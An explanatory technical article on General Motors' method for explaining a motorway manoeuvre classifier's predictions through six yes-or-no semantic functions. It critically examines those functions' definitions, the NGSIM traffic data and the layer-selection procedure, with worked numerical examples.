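# Explaining a driving classifier's decisions with semantic functions of its input parameters

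## Driving classifiers, their inputs and the kinds of explanation

A manoeuvre classifier is a program that takes measurements of the traffic around a vehicle and predicts what the vehicle will do next, such as brake, change lane or keep its course. If it predicts "left lane change in the next five seconds", a passenger who sees this on a display may ask why, and so may an engineer who suspects that the prediction is wrong. The output does not explain the prediction, because it is only a label with a probability. A neural network computes it through a long chain of multiplications and additions, using constants set during training.

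One way to give a reason is to check the traffic for conditions that people have names for. For example, a rule of a few lines can use speeds and lane numbers to determine whether the cars in the left lane are moving faster than the car ahead. If they are, the display can add "because the left lane is faster". Claudia Goldman and Michael Baltaxe of General Motors call such a rule a semantic function. They wrote six of them for motorway traffic and trained an addition to an existing network to output the results. They presented the method in *Why are you predicting this class?* at the IEEE Intelligent Vehicles Symposium in July 2021. General Motors had already filed a provisional patent application on 27 August 2020 and the full application on 17 September 2020. The full application was published on 3 March 2022 as Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe (2022), *Methods, systems, and apparatuses for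 user-understandable explainable learning models* (Goldman and Goldman-Shenhar are the same person). The patent, which lists Baltaxe and Goldman-Shenhar as inventors, was issued on 19 March 2024.

The application names customers and technical personnel as its two audiences. Customers' experience of an automated car should improve when they learn the reasons for its decisions, and technical personnel need insight into its behaviour. Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021), in their survey *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, expect lay users to be content with an explanation that requires little background, and developers to prefer technical detail. There is even a case for telling passengers less, since Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021), in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*, cite studies in which too much information made people anxious and lowered their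 trust. A single clause beginning with "because" therefore suits passengers well. An engineer looking for a fault also needs that clause to be faithful, meaning that it names what the output actually depended on.

### A predictor of motorway traffic

Goldman and Baltaxe explained the predictions of a motorway classifier they took from Deo and Trivedi (2018), *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*, work done at the University of California, San Diego. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual stages of a self-driving car's work as perception and localisation, then planning, then control. Deo and Trivedi's predictor serves the planning stage, because a car that is about to merge, for example, has to estimate where the cars around it will be in a few seconds.

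The vehicle whose motion the classifier predicts is therefore one of the self-driving car's neighbours, driven by a human. The General Motors researchers call it the ego vehicle, a name engineers normally use for the car carrying the sensors. Their usage is convenient but can mislead. "Left lane change" is here a forecast about a human driver, so "because the left lane is faster" could mean either the driver's motive or the network's basis for the forecast. An explanation of the classifier has to give the network's basis.

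The network receives only the positions of the ego vehicle and of every vehicle within 90 feet (27 metres) ahead or behind, in the ego vehicle's lane and the two adjacent ones. Each position is given as x and y coordinates, five times a second over the last three seconds. The y-axis points along the road and the x-axis across it, with the origin at the ego vehicle's current position. The network has to infer speeds from successive positions. *Maneuver-Aware Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2021), which introduces a later model, describes this reliance on positions alone as a weakness of earlier models.

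The network handles this input in three stages.

The encoder is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a network that processes a sequence step by step and keeps a running summary of it. It summarizes each vehicle's track as 64 numbers, using the same weights for every vehicle so the summaries are comparable.

The program then lays a grid of 13 rows and 3 columns around the ego vehicle, with one column per lane and one row for every 15 feet, roughly a car's length, and puts each neighbour's summary into the cell where that neighbour is. Small filters slide over the grid and detect local patterns, such as a car close ahead on the left, wherever they occur. This step is the "convolutional social pooling" in the paper's title. The program joins the result to the ego vehicle's own summary, and Deo and Trivedi call the combined list of numbers the trajectory encoding.

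The decoder, finally, turns the trajectory encoding into a forecast for the next five seconds. It gives one set of probabilities for keeping the lane, changing left and changing right, and another for normal driving and braking. Multiplying the two yields a probability for each of six combined manoeuvres. For each manoeuvre the decoder also outputs a distribution over future positions, and the full forecast is the weighted sum

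P(Y | X) = Σᵢ P(Y | mᵢ, X) · P(mᵢ | X),

where X stands for the past tracks, Y for the ego vehicle's future positions and mᵢ for the i-th manoeuvre.

The labels for these manoeuvres are a little looser than their names suggest. A vehicle counts as braking if its average speed over the next five seconds is below 0.8 times its present speed, whether or not the driver touches the brake pedal. It counts as changing lane from four seconds before it crosses the line until four seconds after. So "left lane change" can apply to a car that has already moved over, and "the left lane" then means the lane to the left of the one it has just entered.

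Deo and Trivedi measured the distance between predicted and real positions. Five seconds ahead, the root-mean-square error was 6.68 metres for a rule that assumes constant velocity, 6.27 metres for a network given only the ego vehicle's own track, and 4.37 metres for a network also given the neighbours' tracks through convolutional pooling. The full model with manoeuvres had a slightly larger error than the pooling network, at 4.52 metres, though its probabilities fitted the real tracks better. Deo and Trivedi do not report a separate hit rate for the manoeuvres. Adding the neighbours' tracks reduced the error by about 30 per cent, so explanations that mention other vehicles refer to inputs the network does use on average. The reduction does not show which vehicle mattered in a given prediction.

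All of the traffic came from two stretches of Californian motorway filmed for NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation), a US government programme that collected data for traffic simulation. According to the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007), eight cameras on a 36-storey building recorded 640 metres of the Hollywood Freeway in Los Angeles from 7:50 to 8:35 a.m. on 15 June 2005. According to the agency's *Interstate 80 Freeway Dataset* (2006), seven cameras recorded 45 minutes of afternoon traffic on 500 metres of road in Emeryville, near San Francisco, on 13 April 2005. Software then extracted each vehicle's position from the video at intervals of a tenth of a second. Deo and Trivedi kept a quarter of the vehicle tracks for testing.

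That is an hour and a half of rush-hour driving, and the network received only the tracks. Deo and Trivedi name the lack of visual and map cues as a limitation, and they left brake lights and turn signals to future work. If a driver braked for debris on the road, the network could pick this up only from how the cars moved.

### Layers, activations and frozen weights

A neural network computes in layers, each made up of units. A typical unit multiplies its inputs by constants called weights, adds the products and applies a simple function to the sum. A layer's activation is the set of values its units take for a given input. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe give a toy example in which a first layer of four units has the activation (0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.1) for one traffic sample. A different sample would generally change these four values but not the weights.

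Training is the process that sets the weights. Deo and Trivedi's procedure adjusted them step by step so as to reduce

−log( P(Y | m_true, X) · P(m_true | X) ),

a quantity that is large when the network gives a low probability to the manoeuvre the driver really performed or to the path the car really took. Nothing in this formula rewards the network for representing a faster lane or a cut-in. If some layer carries information about such things, it does so because the information helped with the forecast, or because it was in the input and survived the computation.

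Freezing a trained network means keeping its weights fixed during any further training. An engineer can then attach new connections to one of its layers and train only those. The same traffic still produces the same activations and prediction, so the new connections cannot damage a tested classifier, but they also cannot make it more reasonable. Goldman and Baltaxe froze their classifier and trained new connections that start from the trajectory encoding.

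### Why coordinates do not read as reasons

Attribution methods explain a prediction by scoring how far each input pushed the output up or down. Omeiza and colleagues classify the result as "input influence". With ten neighbours in range, the predictor receives about 330 numbers (11 vehicles × 15 positions × 2 coordinates). The top line of an attribution might be "x-position of vehicle 3, two seconds ago: +0.08", which would mean nothing to a passenger even if it is accurate.

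Sorting or shortening the list would not help much, as a small invented case shows. Imagine a classifier far simpler than the real one, whose score for a left lane change is just the average speed of two cars in the left lane, A and B, minus the speed of the preceding vehicle. It receives positions in metres, 0.2 seconds apart, so each speed is the difference between two positions times five. Written out in terms of its inputs, the score has these weights:

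| Input (position along the road) | Weight |
|---|---|
| Car A, now | +2.5 |
| Car A, 0.2 seconds ago | −2.5 |
| Car B, now | +2.5 |
| Car B, 0.2 seconds ago | −2.5 |
| Preceding vehicle, now | −5 |
| Preceding vehicle, 0.2 seconds ago | +5 |

The table describes the classifier completely and exactly, but it doesn't mention a faster lane. To find that idea in the table, a reader would have to notice that the weights cancel in pairs, turn each pair back into a speed, and remember which car is in which lane. The computed condition already includes these steps. If A moved 2.4 metres in the last 0.2 seconds, B 2.0 metres and the preceding vehicle 1.4 metres, the left lane averages 11 metres per second against 7, so "the left lane is faster" is true, and a passenger can check this by looking out of the window.

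Camera inputs are harder to relate to the reasons for a decision because they are pixels, which, as Zablocki and colleagues note, do not explicitly express any concepts. Attributing a decision to pixels produces a heat map over the image. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2018) points out that a passenger would probably find replaying such a map less convenient than hearing a sentence.

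Deo and Trivedi themselves use named conditions when they comment on their model's output. In one of their scenes, the predicted car is in a congested lane behind a vehicle that is slowing down. The left lane is also congested, and the right lane is moving much faster. The model gives a high probability to staying in lane and braking and a small one to overtaking on the right. The probability of overtaking grows over three snapshots, half a second apart, as the car alongside moves away. This explanation reads well, but it is an interpretation by eye, because every other car in the scene also moved during that second.

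The attribution list has one advantage here, which is that its scores come from the network. A semantic function takes only the traffic as input, so it would return "the left lane is faster" for this scene even if the classifier had predicted braking. A short explanation is also not necessarily good for passengers. Omeiza and colleagues warn that end users may find influence scores hard to understand when the designers chose them on their own judgement, and they give the same warning about explanations in the form of short rules. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe report accuracy figures for their explanations, but no trial with passengers.

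### Kinds of explanation

Some models are readable by construction. Brewitt, Gyevnar and colleagues' GRIT (2021), listed among Five AI's *Research Publications*, predicts where other vehicles are heading with learned decision trees. A person can follow a decision tree's tests from top to bottom, so the computation is itself the explanation. A network like Deo and Trivedi's can't be read this way, and anyone who wants reasons from it has to produce them after training, or post hoc. Goldman and Baltaxe's explanations are of this kind. Zablocki and colleagues point out that post-hoc explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful, as a transparent system's are by design, and that their designers may even have optimised them to persuade.

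They are also local, meaning that each one explains a single prediction. A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general; the finding that neighbours' tracks reduce the error by about 30 per cent is a modest example. Passengers mostly need local explanations. Zablocki and colleagues point out that in a lawsuit, a court might also require global explanations, and even disclosure of the source code and training data.

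Explanations also differ in the question they answer. Omeiza and colleagues separate "why did you do X?" from "why did you not do Y?" and "what would you do if Z?", and found that answers to the last two are rare in work on driving. Goldman and Baltaxe's system answers the first. It can also rule reasons out, as in one of the application's sample sentences, "brake because cut in from right and not lane slowdown". Goldman and Baltaxe call this contrastive, but it contrasts two reasons for the same manoeuvre. A passenger who asks why the car is about to brake when it could have changed lane is comparing two manoeuvres, and the sample sentence does not answer that question.

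## Six reasons computed from speeds, lanes and gaps

A program that prints "because the left lane is faster" needs an exact test for when that clause is true. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe write the data for one moment of traffic as a list of numbers x₁, …, xₙ and each test as a function of that list. A semantic function is then a rule

f(x₁, …, xₙ) ∈ {0, 1}

that returns 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. The conditions that f₁, …, fₖ test make up the vocabulary, and a program that applies all k functions to one traffic sample gets a row of k zeros and ones. The six motorway functions come in the order open road, cut-in from the left, cut-in from the right, slowdown, left lane faster, right lane faster. The row (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) therefore means that a car has cut in from the right and that the left lane is faster.

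The classifier receives only positions, but the functions also need speeds, lane numbers and the identity of the vehicle ahead. The NGSIM recordings contain all of these. According to *An LSTM Network for Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2018), they give the position of each vehicle's front centre, its lane number and dimensions, and the ID number of the vehicle ahead of it, if there is one.

Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe also allow for people to label the samples by hand. Their second example is a network that predicts whether a passenger on a simulated automated ride feels comfortable. They built its vocabulary on event labels, such as "jaywalker", that came with the data. The motorway training set has more than three million samples, so computing the labels was the only practical choice.

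### The six definitions

| Semantic function | Returns 1 if |
|---|---|
| Open road | the distance headway to the preceding vehicle is more than 90 feet (27.4 metres) |
| Cut-in from the left, cut-in from the right (two functions) | within a four-second interval a different vehicle becomes the preceding vehicle, the ego vehicle stays in its lane, and the road is not open; the newcomer's former lane gives the side |
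| Slowdown | between two frames the gap shrinks by more than 15 per cent and the time headway falls, while the ego vehicle keeps its lane and its preceding vehicle, neither has stopped, and the road is not open |
| Left lane faster | the mean speed of the vehicles 0 to 90 feet ahead in the left lane is higher than the preceding vehicle's speed |
| Right lane faster | the same holds for the right lane |

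A frame is one time step of the recording. The patent application uses "gap" and "headway" without defining either. *Estimating Acceleration and Lane-Changing Dynamics Based on NGSIM Trajectory Data* (Thiemann, Treiber and Kesting, 2008) measures headway from the front of one vehicle to the front of the next, and subtracts the length of the vehicle ahead to get the gap. Time headway is normally the distance headway divided by the follower's speed.

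Some of the conditions in the table prevent certain functions from being true together. Open road excludes both cut-ins and the slowdown, because those three require that the road is not open. A slowdown needs the same preceding vehicle in both frames and a cut-in needs a new one, so both can be true only if the program checks for them over different periods. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe apparently expect this to happen, since one of their sample sentences gives a slowdown and a cut-in as joint reasons for a lane change. The two lane-speed functions can be true or false alongside any of the others. Six yes-or-no answers have 64 possible combinations, and the open-road exclusions leave 36, four with an open road and 32 without.

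### The speed of the left lane

The application contains two versions of "left lane faster". One is pseudocode, a program sketched in near-English. It assumes that lanes have consecutive numbers and that a lane further left has a smaller number, so the lane to the ego vehicle's left is its own lane number minus one. The program goes through the other vehicles, collects those in that lane, averages their speeds and compares the average with the preceding vehicle's speed. The other version, in prose, counts only vehicles up to 90 feet ahead. If L is the set of those vehicles, vᵢ the speed of vehicle i and v_p the speed of the preceding vehicle, the prose version is

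f₅ = 1 if (1/|L|) Σ vᵢ > v_p, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over the vehicles in L and |L| is their number.

Suppose the preceding vehicle drives at 10 metres per second, and two cars in the left lane, both less than 90 feet ahead, drive at 13 and 9. Their mean is 11, so both versions return 1. If a third car in the left lane is 150 feet ahead and drives at 5 metres per second, the prose version excludes it and still returns 1. The pseudocode has no distance limit, so it averages 13, 9 and 5, gets 9, and returns 0.

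The two definitions differ even if the pseudocode receives only the vehicles that the classifier receives, which are all within 90 feet. That assumption removes the car at 150 feet, but the classifier also receives vehicles behind the ego vehicle. If the slow car is 60 feet behind instead, the pseudocode again returns 9, while the prose version, which leaves out vehicles behind, still gives 11. The pseudocode cannot distinguish vehicles ahead from those behind because its inputs include speeds and lane numbers but no positions. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe list the prose version among the functions for training the explanations and offer the pseudocode only as an example, so they probably used the prose version, with its limit, to get their results.

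Both versions also treat the two lanes unequally, using an average speed for the left lane but a single vehicle's speed for the ego vehicle's lane. If the car in front of the preceding vehicle is also within 90 feet and drives at 14 metres per second, a program that averaged the speeds in each lane would get 12 metres per second for the ego vehicle's lane, and the answer would change again.

| Rule | Left lane (m/s) | Ego vehicle's lane (m/s) | Left lane faster? |
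|---|---|---|---|
| Average 0 to 90 feet ahead against the preceding vehicle | 11 | 10 | yes |
| Average of the whole left lane against the preceding vehicle | 9 | 10 | no |
| Averages 0 to 90 feet ahead in both lanes | 11 | 12 | no |

Each of these rules makes some sense. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry cares about the lorry's speed, which supports using the preceding vehicle alone. A driver who can see a queue forming 150 feet ahead in the left lane will not want to join it.

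An empty left lane causes a worse problem. With no vehicles to average, the program divides zero by zero. In some programming languages, this stops the program with an error. In others, it produces a "not a number" value, and because every "greater than" comparison with that value is false, the function returns 0. In the application, 0 means "slower or equal" here, so the left lane would count as no faster even though it is empty. The same thing happens when the vehicle is already in the leftmost lane.

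Empty stretches of 90 feet (27 metres) are not rare, even in busy traffic. Thiemann and colleagues found an average headway of 8.3 metres between standing cars, so about three fit into 90 feet. But in traffic moving at 15 to 22 metres per second, they found a mean time gap of 1.9 seconds, or 38 metres at 20 metres per second. At that spacing, the 90-foot stretch often contains one car or none. A third output value, "undefined", would solve the problem, but Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe do not include one. It would matter most for their sentences of the form "because of this and not that", because the "not" part comes from the zeros.

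The functions also have no margin, so a left lane at 10.1 metres per second counts as "faster" than a preceding vehicle at 10.0. If all lanes flow at the same speed, chance differences will make each lane-speed function return 1 about half the time. This probably helps explain why, in the application, each of the two lane-speed conditions is true about three times as often as open road, the next most frequent condition.

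The speeds in the NGSIM files are not accurate enough for such fine comparisons. Thiemann and colleagues found that the speeds cluster around values roughly 0.7 metres per second apart. They suspect this is an artefact of later data processing, and they smoothed every speed over about a second before using it. *The highD Dataset* (2018), which introduces a rival set of recordings from German motorways, describes the raw NGSIM tracks as unfit for further analysis because some vehicles appear to collide and some speeds make no physical sense. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe mention noise reduction only in a general list of possible ways to process the inputs.

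A margin of about 1 metre per second would remove most of the accidental hits, but also many real ones. Thiemann and colleagues compared the speeds of the leading vehicles in the lane a driver moved into and the lane the driver left. The one in the new lane was faster on average, and its advantage grew by about 1 metre per second before the change. This is the best evidence for the two lane-speed functions, because it links almost the same comparison to what drivers then did. However, it is an average over very scattered data, and the typical advantage is hardly larger than the measurement error.

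A faster lane may also be of no use to the ego vehicle. According to the Federal Highway Administration, one of the six lanes at the Interstate 80 site is a high-occupancy lane, which generally only vehicles with enough occupants may use. The agency also describes an auxiliary lane at the Los Angeles site that runs from an on-ramp to an off-ramp, so "the right lane is faster" can refer to a lane that is about to leave the motorway. The functions also don't account for whether there is room to move over. Sharma et al. (2026) recorded 72 lane-change tests with automated vehicles and varied relative speed and relative spacing as separate factors in the decision, but the semantic functions for the neighbouring lanes include only relative speed.

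### Ninety feet of open road

The open-road function uses a fixed distance, but how much time that distance gives a driver depends on speed. A preceding vehicle 28 metres ahead is just beyond the limit. The ego vehicle covers 28 metres in 5.6 seconds at 5 metres per second, and in 0.93 seconds at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres per hour). If the vehicle ahead is 5 metres long, the ego vehicle would cover the clear space between them in only 0.77 seconds at the higher speed. The function returns 1 at both speeds, so the program can print "normal driving because road is open" for a car that is tailgating.

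The recordings contain little traffic at 30 metres per second, so this extreme case hardly affected the published results. But the limit is already too short at moderate speeds. A driver at 20 metres per second who keeps the mean gap of 1.9 seconds is 38 metres behind the next car, which the function counts as an open road. Thiemann and colleagues call traffic at such speeds "bound" rather than free, because drivers have to adapt to the vehicle ahead.

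The one good argument for 90 feet is that the classifier receives no information about vehicles beyond that distance. "Open road" therefore means that the network's input contains no vehicle ahead in the ego vehicle's lane. The threshold is poor for informing a passenger but right for an engineer who wants to know what information the network had. A time-based limit, such as two seconds of headway, would be closer to what people mean by an open road but would reflect the network's input less accurately.

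The same fact is also a problem for the lane-speed functions, which use the preceding vehicle's speed however far away that vehicle is. If it is 200 feet ahead, "open road" is true, and "left lane faster" is a comparison with a speed the classifier never received in any form.

The definition also doesn't cover the case where there is no preceding vehicle. A program that stores the missing headway as zero will classify an empty road as not open, because zero is less than 90. A program that treats a missing vehicle as an open road can be wrong near the end of the filmed stretch, where the next car may have left the picture. Thiemann and colleagues discarded data points close to that boundary for this reason.

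### A slowdown in which nobody slows down

The slowdown function checks whether the gap has shrunk, not whether any vehicle has slowed, so it can also return 1 when the vehicle behind speeds up. For example, the ego vehicle may be 20 metres behind the preceding vehicle, with both travelling at a steady 10 metres per second. If the ego vehicle then accelerates to 12 and stays there for two seconds, the distance falls by 20 per cent to 16 metres, and the time headway falls from 2.0 to 1.3 seconds. Every condition holds, so the function returns 1. If the classifier also predicts braking, the display gives a slowdown in the lane as the reason, although the ego vehicle's own acceleration shrank the gap.

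It can also miss a real slowdown. Let both vehicles brake from 15 to 10 metres per second while the distance between them shrinks from 25 to 20 metres. The gap condition holds, since 20 per cent has gone. But the time headway has risen from 1.7 to 2.0 seconds because the ego vehicle is now slower, and the function returns 0. In general, if s is the distance and v the ego vehicle's speed, and s′ and v′ are their later values, the time headway falls only if

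v′/v > s′/s.

If the gap has shrunk by 20 per cent, the ego vehicle must still have more than 80 per cent of its speed. The function therefore detects moments when the gap is closing and the driver has not yet responded much. It is sensible to look for such moments before a forecast of braking, and the condition may be there for that purpose, but "the gap is closing" would be a more accurate name. The function also requires that the preceding vehicle has not stopped, so one that brakes to a standstill does not count.

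Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe do not give the interval between the two frames, which matters a great deal. Over 0.2 seconds, the classifier's own time step, a 20-metre distance can shrink by 15 per cent only if the ego vehicle closes in at 15 metres per second, which in dense traffic means an imminent crash. Over three seconds, a closing speed of 1 metre per second produces the same change. The application counts some 50,000 slowdowns in the training data, so the frames were probably much more than 0.2 seconds apart.

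The result also depends on whether "gap" includes the length of the preceding vehicle. If the distance between the fronts of the two vehicles falls from 20 to 17.2 metres, it shrinks by 14 per cent, which is not enough. If the preceding vehicle is 5 metres long and its length is excluded, the gap falls from 15 to 12.2 metres, or by 19 per cent, which is enough.

Comparing the preceding vehicle's speed in the two frames would be an obvious fix. Using distances has some merit, though, because the NGSIM speeds are calculated from positions, which greatly amplifies the noise, as Thiemann and colleagues point out.

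### When a cut-in counts

The cut-in functions are the most carefully built of the six. The preceding vehicle can change for three reasons: another car moves in, the old preceding vehicle moves out, or the ego vehicle changes lane. Requiring the ego vehicle to stay in its lane rules out the third case. Checking which lane the new preceding vehicle came from rules out the second, because when the old one leaves, the next vehicle ahead was already in the ego vehicle's lane.

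This works if "former lane" means the lane in the frame just before the change, but looking back further can produce a false cut-in. Suppose a car moves from the left lane into the ego vehicle's lane, ahead of the preceding vehicle, and two seconds later the preceding vehicle leaves. That car is now directly ahead of the ego vehicle and was in the left lane three seconds ago, so a function that looks back that far reports a cut-in from the left, although no car moved into the space directly in front of the ego vehicle.

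The more serious uncertainty is whether the four-second interval covers the time before the prediction, after it, or both. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe describe it only as a "4 secs interval limitation of paper", presumably referring to Deo and Trivedi's paper, whose lane-change label covers four seconds on either side of the crossing. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe's sample sentences don't settle the matter. "Brake because cut in from the right" suggests that the cut-in has already happened, but another sentence, about a vehicle that slowed down because another vehicle "might cut in", suggests that it hasn't.

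If the four-second interval lies in the past, the classifier has received the traffic data behind the condition for all but the first second, since its input covers only three. If the interval lies in the future, the label names an event that is missing from the input. A driver may well brake two seconds from now because a car cuts in one second from now, but that cut-in could not be the reason for the network's prediction. The input would contain at most an early sign, such as a neighbouring car drifting towards the line, and "cut-in from the right" would then be a second forecast offered as the reason for the first.

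Even a past cut-in has no exact time. The NGSIM software assigns a vehicle to the lane that contains the midpoint of its front bumper. Thiemann and colleagues found that vehicles straddle two lanes for a mean of 4.0 seconds during a lane change, with a standard deviation of 2.3 seconds. If the lane number changes about halfway through, a typical vehicle cutting in has been entering the lane for about two seconds before the function can return 1, and an attentive driver will already have reacted.

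Tracking errors can produce false cut-ins. When Thiemann and colleagues checked the processed video, they saw that the tracking software sometimes put a vehicle across the lane boundary by mistake and moved it back a few time steps later. The semantic function counts this as a cut-in because the car has a new preceding vehicle from the neighbouring lane. Thiemann and colleagues discarded every lane change that came within five seconds of another one, which also removed some real manoeuvres. The application describes no comparable filter, so some training labels probably record tracking errors.

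### Merging categories with "or"

An engineer can also build new functions from existing ones. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe give the example of two functions, f₁ for "a pedestrian is crossing" and f₂ for "an animal is crossing", and define a third,

g = f₁ or f₂,

which returns 1 if at least one of them does. They name the new category "vulnerable road user". The purpose is to give users a simpler explanation in complex surroundings, by replacing several narrow categories with a broad one or technical terms with everyday synonyms. A synonym is harmless because it only changes the label. (Their own example goes the wrong way in this respect, since "pedestrian" is a plainer word for most passengers than "vulnerable road user".)

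"Or" loses information only when the answer is yes. If g is 0, we know there is neither a pedestrian nor an animal. If g is 1, there could be a pedestrian, an animal, or both. An engineer who has only a log of g can't find out why a car keeps braking for deer.

Merging categories can produce motorway explanations that are true but make no sense. If an engineer combines "left lane faster" and "right lane faster" into "a neighbouring lane is faster", the program can print that the vehicle will move left because a neighbouring lane is faster, even when only the right lane is. With the original categories, a reader would notice at once that the reason didn't match the lane change. Merging the two cut-in categories would do less harm, because a driver brakes for a car from either side. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe report their motorway results with the six categories unmerged.

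The paper suggests merging categories after measuring how well the network's layers separate them, which is an awkward point to do it. If a program often confuses pedestrians with animals and someone merges the two outputs, every one of those confusions becomes a correct answer, although the program has learned nothing new. A higher score after a merger is therefore no sign of better explanations unless the old categories stay available for comparison. A program can easily keep them by storing f₁ and f₂ for the engineer and computing g only for the passenger's display.

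## Reading the named conditions from a trained classifier

A program can evaluate the six functions without any neural network. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe use the results as an answer key: they attach new connections to the finished classifier and train them to reproduce the zeros and ones from the classifier's internal values. The procedure has six steps:

1. Label every training and test sample with the semantic categories.
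2. For each layer of the classifier, average the activations of the training samples in each category.
3. Score each layer by how often a test sample's activation lies nearest to the average for its own category.
4. Choose the layer with the highest score.
5. Freeze the classifier and train a semantic branch that starts from the chosen layer.
6. Put the classifier's prediction and the branch's output into a fixed sentence.

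### Finding the best layer

An early layer still holds much of the input, while the last one needs to hold only the decision. A branch that starts too late may therefore have little left to work with. To compare the layers, Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe compute a centroid, or average activation, for every layer L and semantic category w:

A(L, w) = (1/|w|) Σ activation_L(x),

where the sum runs over the training samples x in category w and |w| is their number. Then they run N test samples through the classifier and compute

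semantic accuracy(L) = (1/N) Σᵢ f_L(i),

where f_L(i) is 1 if the activation of test sample i in layer L is closer to the centroid of its own category than to any other centroid, and 0 otherwise. The branch starts from the layer with the highest semantic accuracy, which they call L*.

They illustrate this with an imaginary set of 100 samples. Each sample gives the location and speed of the user's car and three other cars, eight numbers in all. The training set has 40 samples labeled "another vehicle is cutting me in" and 40 labeled "my road is open". The test set has 7 cut-ins and 13 open roads. The classifier has five layers of four units each, so training produces ten centroids, X1 to X5 for the cut-ins and Y1 to Y5 for the open roads.

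Suppose X1 is (0.2, 0.3, 0.7, 0.1), Y1 is (0.6, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1), and one test cut-in has the activation (0.3, 0.3, 0.6, 0.1) in the first layer. Its squared distance is 0.02 from X1 and 0.25 from Y1, so the layer scores a point. If the layer also scores for five of the other six cut-ins and for 10 of the 13 open roads, its semantic accuracy is 16/20, or 0.80. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most of the test samples are open roads. A useless layer whose activations all lay nearer to Y1 would still score 13/20, or 0.65.

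The measure can also underrate a layer. For example, a unit's value might be about 0.1 for cut-ins from the left, 0.9 for cut-ins from the right and 0.5 for an open road. If an engineer has merged the two equally common kinds of cut-in into one category, that category's average is 0.5, the same as for the open road. The centroids then cannot separate the two categories, although a branch with a few units could do so perfectly.

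The formula also assumes that each sample belongs to exactly one category, which is often false on the motorway. When both neighbouring lanes are faster, the sample belongs to two categories but can be nearest to only one of their centroids. When none of the six conditions holds, the sample has no matching centroid. An engineer could fix this by computing a "yes" centroid and a "no" centroid for each condition, but the application doesn't describe this.

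### Training the branch and filling in the sentence

The branch turns the activation of the chosen layer into a score between 0 and 1 for each semantic category. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe suggest cross-entropy as the quantity to reduce in training. For a set of yes-or-no conditions, its usual form is

−Σⱼ [ yⱼ log pⱼ + (1 − yⱼ) log(1 − pⱼ) ],

where yⱼ is the label from the j-th semantic function and pⱼ is the branch's score for it. The sum is large when the branch gives a low score to a true condition or a high score to a false one.

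The classifier's prediction does not appear in this formula. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe write that the branch should capture the category "closest to the predicted class", but their semantic functions take only the traffic as input. Their test of the branch ignores the prediction too. If the classifier wrongly predicts a left lane change while the left lane is faster, "because the left lane is faster" counts as a correct explanation.

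A component called the explanation maker then fills in the template "Output is … because of …", putting the classifier's prediction in the first gap and the branch's category in the second. For the motorway, the branch gives six yes-or-no answers, so the second gap can hold several reasons, or a reason and a statement that another condition is absent. The template includes no check that the prediction and the contents of the second gap are consistent.

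### Comfort on a simulated taxi ride

Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe carried out the whole procedure, including the choice of layer, on their second example, the classifier that predicts passengers' comfort. The classifier comes from *Adaptive Driving Agent* (Goldman, Harounian and colleagues, 2020), in which people sat in front of three screens for a simulated taxi ride through San Francisco. Each person rode the same five-minute route four times and met the same eleven events, such as a traffic jam, a cyclist and a jaywalker. Passengers could use a tablet to ask for changes such as less speed or a larger gap. The researchers treated a request as a sign of discomfort and no request as a sign of comfort.

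The classifier is a convolutional network, which slides small filters along a sequence of measurements. It processes eleven half-seconds at a time and receives 24 numbers for each, including the car's speed, its acceleration and the distance to the car in front. On test data it was right 95.44 per cent of the time. The application puts the number of participants at over 100, but Goldman and colleagues report 94 in three studies. They trained this classifier on data from the first two studies, which had 60 participants in total.

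For the explanations, Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe turned the eleven events into eight categories: traffic, bicycle, pedestrian, open road, cut-in, hazard, dense traffic and jaywalker. They used 72,432 samples for training and 18,059 for testing. They also trained a branch on every layer, so one can check whether semantic accuracy had identified the best layer. Explanation accuracy here is the share of test samples for which the branch outputs the labeled category.

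| Layer | Semantic accuracy | Explanation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.942 | 1.0 |
| First pooling layer | 0.716 | 0.999 |
| Second pooling layer (chosen) | 0.742 | 0.984 |
| Third pooling layer | 0.386 | 0.863 |
| First dense layer | 0.242 | 0.395 |
| Second dense layer | 0.139 | 0.243 |
| Third dense layer | 0.137 | 0.237 |

A pooling layer condenses its input, typically by keeping only the largest value in each small group of neighbouring values. In a dense layer, every unit receives all the values from the previous layer.

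The perfect score at the input means little, because the input contains the answer. Eleven of its 24 numbers encode which of the predefined events is happening, and the eight categories are a coarser version of these events. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe acknowledge this and present the experiment as showing that the method is feasible. They measured how far through the network the information already in the input is preserved.

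The category information survives well through the first two pooling layers and then fades. At the last layer, the branch identifies the right category in only 24 per cent of cases. Random guessing among the eight categories would be right 12.5 per cent of the time, and always choosing the most common one might do better, but the application does not give the categories' shares. This fading is expected in a network that must reduce everything to "comfortable" or "uncomfortable", but it also raises doubts about whether the network can be said to decide "because" of a category.

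Semantic accuracy worked reasonably well for choosing a layer. Strictly applied, the rule would have selected the input, so the researchers evidently considered only the layers inside the network. Of these, the second pooling layer had the highest semantic accuracy, although a branch on the first pooling layer makes fewer mistakes, about 18 in the test set against about 290 for a branch on the second. Apart from this swap, semantic accuracy and branch accuracy rank the layers in the same order. The value of a layer's semantic accuracy is a poor guide to what its branch can achieve, since the third pooling layer has only 0.386 but supports a branch with 0.863. The researchers were able to train a branch on every layer and didn't need the shortcut, which would be more useful for a network with hundreds of layers.

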